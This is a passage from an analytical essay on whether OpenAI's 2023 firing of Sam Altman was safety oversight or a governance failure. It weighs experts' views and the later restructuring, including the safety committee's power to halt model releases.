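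Their evidence supports the conclusion less well. Most of Toner's examples are about whether Altman was honest with the board, and a chief executive can mislead a board even at a charity with no investors. The profit motive explains the revolt better than it explains the conduct that led to the firing. The directors' mistakes may also explain why the firing failed. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters". The board might have prevailed if it had checked its evidence and shown some of it to the staff.

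Toner and McCauley could reasonably answer that a safeguard is unreliable if it works only when directors make no serious mistakes. Regulators also make mistakes and depend on companies for information, but a law can let regulators demand documents and impose fines, and a company's staff cannot overturn their decisions by threatening to resign. OpenAI's experience is therefore a better argument for adding outside oversight than for giving up on boards.

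At the trial McCauley made a narrower argument, which does not depend on profit having caused the trouble and which the evidence supports better. She said that if "it all comes down to one CEO" making decisions that affect the public good, "that's very suboptimal". Altman had taken a similar position before the firing, when he told the Senate that he would create a licensing agency for the most capable AI systems and require independent audits.

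## Was the firing an act of safety oversight or a failure of corporate governance?

The firing was partly an act of safety oversight and partly a failure of governance. The directors removed Altman because they thought they could no longer supervise him, and safety was a large part of what they had to supervise, but they handled the removal badly. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most governance experts who criticised the board did not say it was wrong to fire him.

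### What the board's critics objected to

Critics of the board claim that the directors should not have fired Altman, that they handled the firing badly, and that OpenAI's structure made a breakdown likely. People often conflate these claims, but each can be true without the others.

The most common complaints were about procedure. Evan Epstein, who directs the Center for Business Law at UC Law San Francisco, could not believe that the board's chair had not known. He told MacLellan during the crisis that the investors' surprise "shows how little governance this thing has". Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, objected to the Friday-afternoon announcement, which left no time to reassure employees. But she thought the directors might have been right to fire Altman. Out of concern for the mission, she worried that they had risked losing control over the direction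 of AI by handling the firing badly.

Charles Elson, a retired corporate-governance professor at the University of Delaware, blamed OpenAI's structure. "A for-profit and nonprofit don't mix," he told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023, as relayed by OODA Loop, and he advised the new board to drop nonprofit control as soon as it reasonably could. But in *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), he and two practising lawyers wrote that material concerns about a chief executive's candour, the board's stated reason for the firing, could be grounds for dismissal.

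Others defended the structure or blamed the people who built it. Jason Schloetzer, a Georgetown business professor, told MacLellan that the nonprofit had made sense for OpenAI's strategy, though the pressure to make money may have been too great. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* called the board weak but "set up to fail", because one board with one mission had to run both a charity and a business while the founders on it drifted apart. The article goes too far in claiming that the independent directors had signed up to oversee a simple nonprofit, because Toner joined in 2021, two years after OpenAI created the for-profit subsidiary.

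Few experts argued that the decision itself was wrong. Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Board Turbulence* (2024) came closest when it asked whether the directors should have let the money Altman brought in outweigh any harm to the mission, and inferred from his quick return that they should have. But his return shows how much power he had, not whether keeping him was good for the mission. Taylor and Summers offered better evidence when they wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of nearly daily contact. Their experience is relevant to whether he could work honestly with a board, but it reveals little about how he had treated their predecessors, because he had recently lost his job for a lack of candour.

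Sonnenfeld's known writing does not place him in any of these camps, though his Harvard standards would put him closest to the critics of procedure. In October 2025, Sonnenfeld and Henriques (2025) wrote at length about OpenAI's deals with chipmakers in *Dizzying deal delirium* without mentioning the firing. They named a governance conflict as one of three likely ways for the AI bubble to burst, compared AI companies to the cryptocurrency exchanges of the early 2020s, and complained of "disparate governance practices and minimal regulatory oversight". This suggests that Sonnenfeld thinks supervision of AI companies is too weak, but it does not show whether he thinks the four directors contributed to that weakness or tried to correct it.

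### The case for safety oversight

Within a week of Altman's return, Ann Skeet, who works on leadership ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, defended the firing in *OpenAI’s board might have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice* (Skeet, 2023). She argued that a nonprofit's directors have a special duty to see that it meets its mission, and have cause to act if they think the chief executive is not fulfilling it. She cited reports that Altman was trying to start two other companies, but acknowledged that the public did not yet know how he had misled the board. Her argument therefore better supports the directors' duty to the mission than the claim that Altman had failed it. She also criticized Toner, one of the directors, saying that Toner's research paper was a conflict of interest and that she should have resigned if she felt strongly about writing it.

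Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a prominent critic of the AI industry, was more concerned with the reversal of the firing. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI investors' race to reinstate Sam Altman*, quotes him saying that the "tail thus appears to have wagged the dog", meaning that employees and investors in the for-profit arm had set out to overturn the decisions of the nonprofit that controlled it. Marcus thought this endangered the mission "if there was any substance at all to the Board's concerns". His worry applies even if those concerns had no substance, because employees and investors could probably reverse a justified dismissal in the same way.

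The people involved denied that safety was the reason for the firing, which is the main difficulty for the safety-oversight reading. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the firing was about trust, not AI safety (Fortune, 2023). Shear, the second interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not acted over "any specific disagreement on safety". But Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Sutskever told staff the day after the firing that it had been necessary to make sure OpenAI built technology that "benefits all of humanity".

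An intermediate view accounts for both the denials and Sutskever's remark. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024), by the nonprofit law specialists Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, says the directors seemed worried that they were becoming less able to supervise Altman and to tell whether he was advancing the nonprofit's purposes. If so, the paper says, they were "acting responsibly". On this view, the directors could have doubted that they would find out if a product were dangerous without objecting to any particular one.

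This argument risks turning every falsehood into a safety issue. Altman's ownership of the startup fund, for example, had little to do with whether OpenAI's models were safe, although hiding it would be a reason to doubt his word on other subjects. The intermediate view is most convincing where the false information was about the safety reviews.

### One dispute, three explanations

The disputed safety approvals are the best test of this question. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's Firing* (2025) reports that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation, which showed that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, according to the same summary, Microsoft began testing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Altman and Brockman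 did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director learned of it afterwards in a hallway.

If all of this is accurate, someone who favours the corporate-governance reading would see a reporting failure, perhaps a careless one, in a company whose directors had no routine way to check what the chief executive told them. On this view, the board should have put the matter on record and created a way to check. Elson and his co-authors recommend a formal system for executives to report on AI safety, and cite Delaware court decisions involving McDonald's that held that officers as well as directors have a duty of oversight. A commenter in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): We learned about ChatGPT*, an online discussion of Toner's interview, thought the conduct she described called for an investigation and written statements from Altman. Under this approach, dismissal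 would have come later, after a warning, when the board had a successor ready and a written record to show the staff.

Someone who favours the safety-oversight reading would say that letting a model reach users without its safety review was a harm, even if it hurt nobody, and that preventing a repeat mattered more than Altman's motives. On this view, the directors should have suspended the test in India and the two unapproved enhancements until the panel had examined them, and ordered the panel to report directly to the board.

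On the intermediate view, the most worrying fact is that the directors found out by chance. Toner happened to ask for paperwork, and her colleague happened to be in the right hallway. They could not know how many of Altman's other assurances were wrong, so they should next have checked those assurances and replaced him if they found more false ones. Letting the panel report directly to the board would have helped, but it might not have removed the need for a dismissal, because panel members may hesitate to contradict a chief executive who has power over their careers.

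All three approaches call for action soon after the discovery, but WilmerHale found that the directors had still not made a full inquiry by November 2023, most of a year later. The approvals therefore strengthen both the case for removing Altman and the case that the board was slow to gather the evidence it needed.

### How a duty to the mission changes the standard

Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is registered, applies largely the same law to nonprofit directors as to company directors. Foley & Lardner explain that the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of the material facts before they decide. A charitable mission therefore doesn't excuse directors from investigating properly.

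Directors of an ordinary company who destroy billions of dollars in value must argue that shareholders will gain in the end. Because of OpenAI's mission, its directors instead had to argue that the firing served the nonprofit's purpose. Investors had accepted this in an operating agreement, which Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quote as advising them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

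Foley & Lardner doubt that the law lets directors put humanity first to the exclusion of investors and employees. Elson dislikes the structure, but he and his co-authors wrote that a nonprofit's directors owe their duty to its charitable mission even when the mission is vague, and must be especially disciplined about serving it. Elson and his co-authors are more persuasive, because the investors had agreed to those terms and Foley & Lardner cite no authority for their doubts.

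The directors couldn't ignore employees and investors, because the mission depended on both. Skeet pointed out that OpenAI could not do research or deploy anything if most of its staff left or its funding ran out. Failing to foresee a staff revolt is therefore careless towards the mission, even if it doesn't wrong the staff.

The same reasoning applies to the board's reported remark that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. The remark had some basis in OpenAI's charter, which committed the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious rival that came close to artificial general intelligence first. But Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone who wanted to leave, so destroying OpenAI would probably have moved much of its work to a company whose directors had no such duty to humanity.

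A duty to humanity is also hard to enforce, because humanity cannot vote directors out. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objected that everyone was at the mercy of four people who had explained themselves only "in the vaguest of terms". State attorneys general can intervene in a charity, but Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz warned that depleted budgets would make it hard for regulators to intervene effectively. With so few outside checks, the directors had more reason than an ordinary board to explain their decision.

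Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School think the lack of accountability endangers the mission itself. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports that they compare OpenAI's board with that of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream brand Unilever bought in 2000. Ben & Jerry's independent board, which was responsible for protecting the brand's social mission, announced in 2021 that it would stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories. The dispute contributed to Unilever losing billions of dollars in value, and Unilever then transferred the rights so that sales could continue. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors likewise endangered investors and weakened the cause they meant to protect, since most of them lost their seats and several safety researchers later left.

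The comparison is a good warning about overreach, but giving investors more power over the directors would not obviously have protected OpenAI's mission. It would have given investors a formal way to do what they and the staff did informally. At Anthropic, a supermajority of investors can reportedly remove the mission's guardians, and Fried and Reiter recognise that this may make the guardians less effective on safety.

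### Would consultation have made the removal last?

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, praised the four directors for courage "uncommon in the boardroom" but thought they should have consulted Microsoft before a decision that might shut OpenAI down. The newspaper argued that Microsoft could have helped them judge whether the firing was sensible if it had held a board seat. Foley & Lardner argued more broadly that boards should plan several steps ahead with lawyers, bankers and public-relations advisers, who see many more crises than any director does.

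Toner answered that Altman would have stopped the vote if he had heard about it. Casey Newton, who wrote the Platformer article, thought the board would have lost to Altman even if it had communicated well. The Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, whom Mollman quotes, called OpenAI's structure "a time bomb", because OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its money and computing power, which gave Microsoft control in practice. If Kahn was right, consulting Microsoft would have been close to asking its permission. Nadella's support for Altman that weekend suggests Nadella would have refused, and he might well have told Altman.

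Consulting Microsoft or the wider staff before the vote would therefore probably have let Altman block his dismissal. It could still have been useful, because the directors would have learned how little support they had and might have chosen a lesser measure, such as an outside investigation, instead of attempting a dismissal that failed.

The directors could have improved their chances by having outside lawyers check the evidence, choosing an interim chief executive who had read it and agreed with the decision, and briefing Microsoft and senior staff in detail as soon as Altman knew. They could have done all this without telling his allies in advance. Murati's quick turn against the board suggests that her agreement was especially important.

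Waiting until the staff share sale had closed would have removed one motive for the revolt, but it would have let investors buy shares while the directors were planning something likely to reduce their value. Better preparation might not have been enough, as Newton believed. But this dismissal was so poorly prepared that the board's defeat is only weak evidence that no dismissal could have lasted.

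### The judgements compared

| | Sonnenfeld | WilmerHale, in OpenAI's summary | Toner and McCauley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause of the firing | Not stated | Loss of trust in Altman, not concern about product safety | Years of withheld and false information from Altman |
| Was it justified? | Not stated | Within the board's discretion, but not required | Yes |
| Procedure | Not stated for OpenAI; he wanted an independent investigation and a public explanation at Harvard | Rushed, with no notice to key stakeholders, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond | Toner: secrecy was necessary because Altman would have blocked the vote |
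| Remedy | Not stated | Not stated; OpenAI's board announced its own governance changes | Government regulation |

WilmerHale and the former directors disagree less than their supporters do, since both attribute the firing to lost trust.

### Which problem did OpenAI's reforms address?

OpenAI's early board changes mostly addressed the complaint that its directors were inexperienced. The experts in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) still wanted more knowledge of AI on the board and a proper succession plan, so that the company would depend less on one person. The three outside directors who joined in March 2024 had run or advised large organisations, but the blog post *OpenAI: The Board Expands* found no sign that any of them had technical knowledge of AI or a record on AI safety.

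The restructuring of October 2025 went further. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that OpenAI turned its commercial business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the corporation and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds.

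The new structure only partly satisfies critics of the old one. OpenAI kept the nonprofit control that Elson wanted to end. It did create a separate board for the business, as INSEAD Knowledge had recommended, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on that board. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with such an overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

People who wanted the mission to have more legal force also objected to the restructuring. While it was still a proposal, the campaign Not For Private Gain warned that, unlike the old structure, it would not by default create an enforceable duty to put the mission above everything else. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), who both belong to a coalition that has challenged the restructuring, note in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation has sole authority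 over "safety and security decisions", but that the company's articles of incorporation do not define the term.

The committee's power to halt releases most directly addresses the view that the problem was safety oversight. The former board could already fire Altman, but this was so drastic that employees and investors united against it. Stopping one model would affect them much less, so directors may find that power easier to use. In the dispute over GPT-4, the committee could have held back the unapproved enhancements without deciding whether Altman should keep his job.

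It could have done so only if it had known about them. Stokel-Walker reports that, under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal group assesses each model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can intervene to halt a release, but it still needs accurate information from inside the company, so this power does not by itself solve the problem of candour.

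Independent and expert members make it easier for a safety committee to spot false or missing information. The chair of OpenAI's committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, as a director and a non-voting observer on the commercial board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he was also joining the safety committee, and that his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wanted outsiders to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would make everyone rely less on a chief executive's word.

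The reforms do little to prevent the threat of mass resignation that reversed the firing. Although the foundation can replace every director of the company, it cannot make employees stay, so a board that dismissed Altman today could face the same threat.
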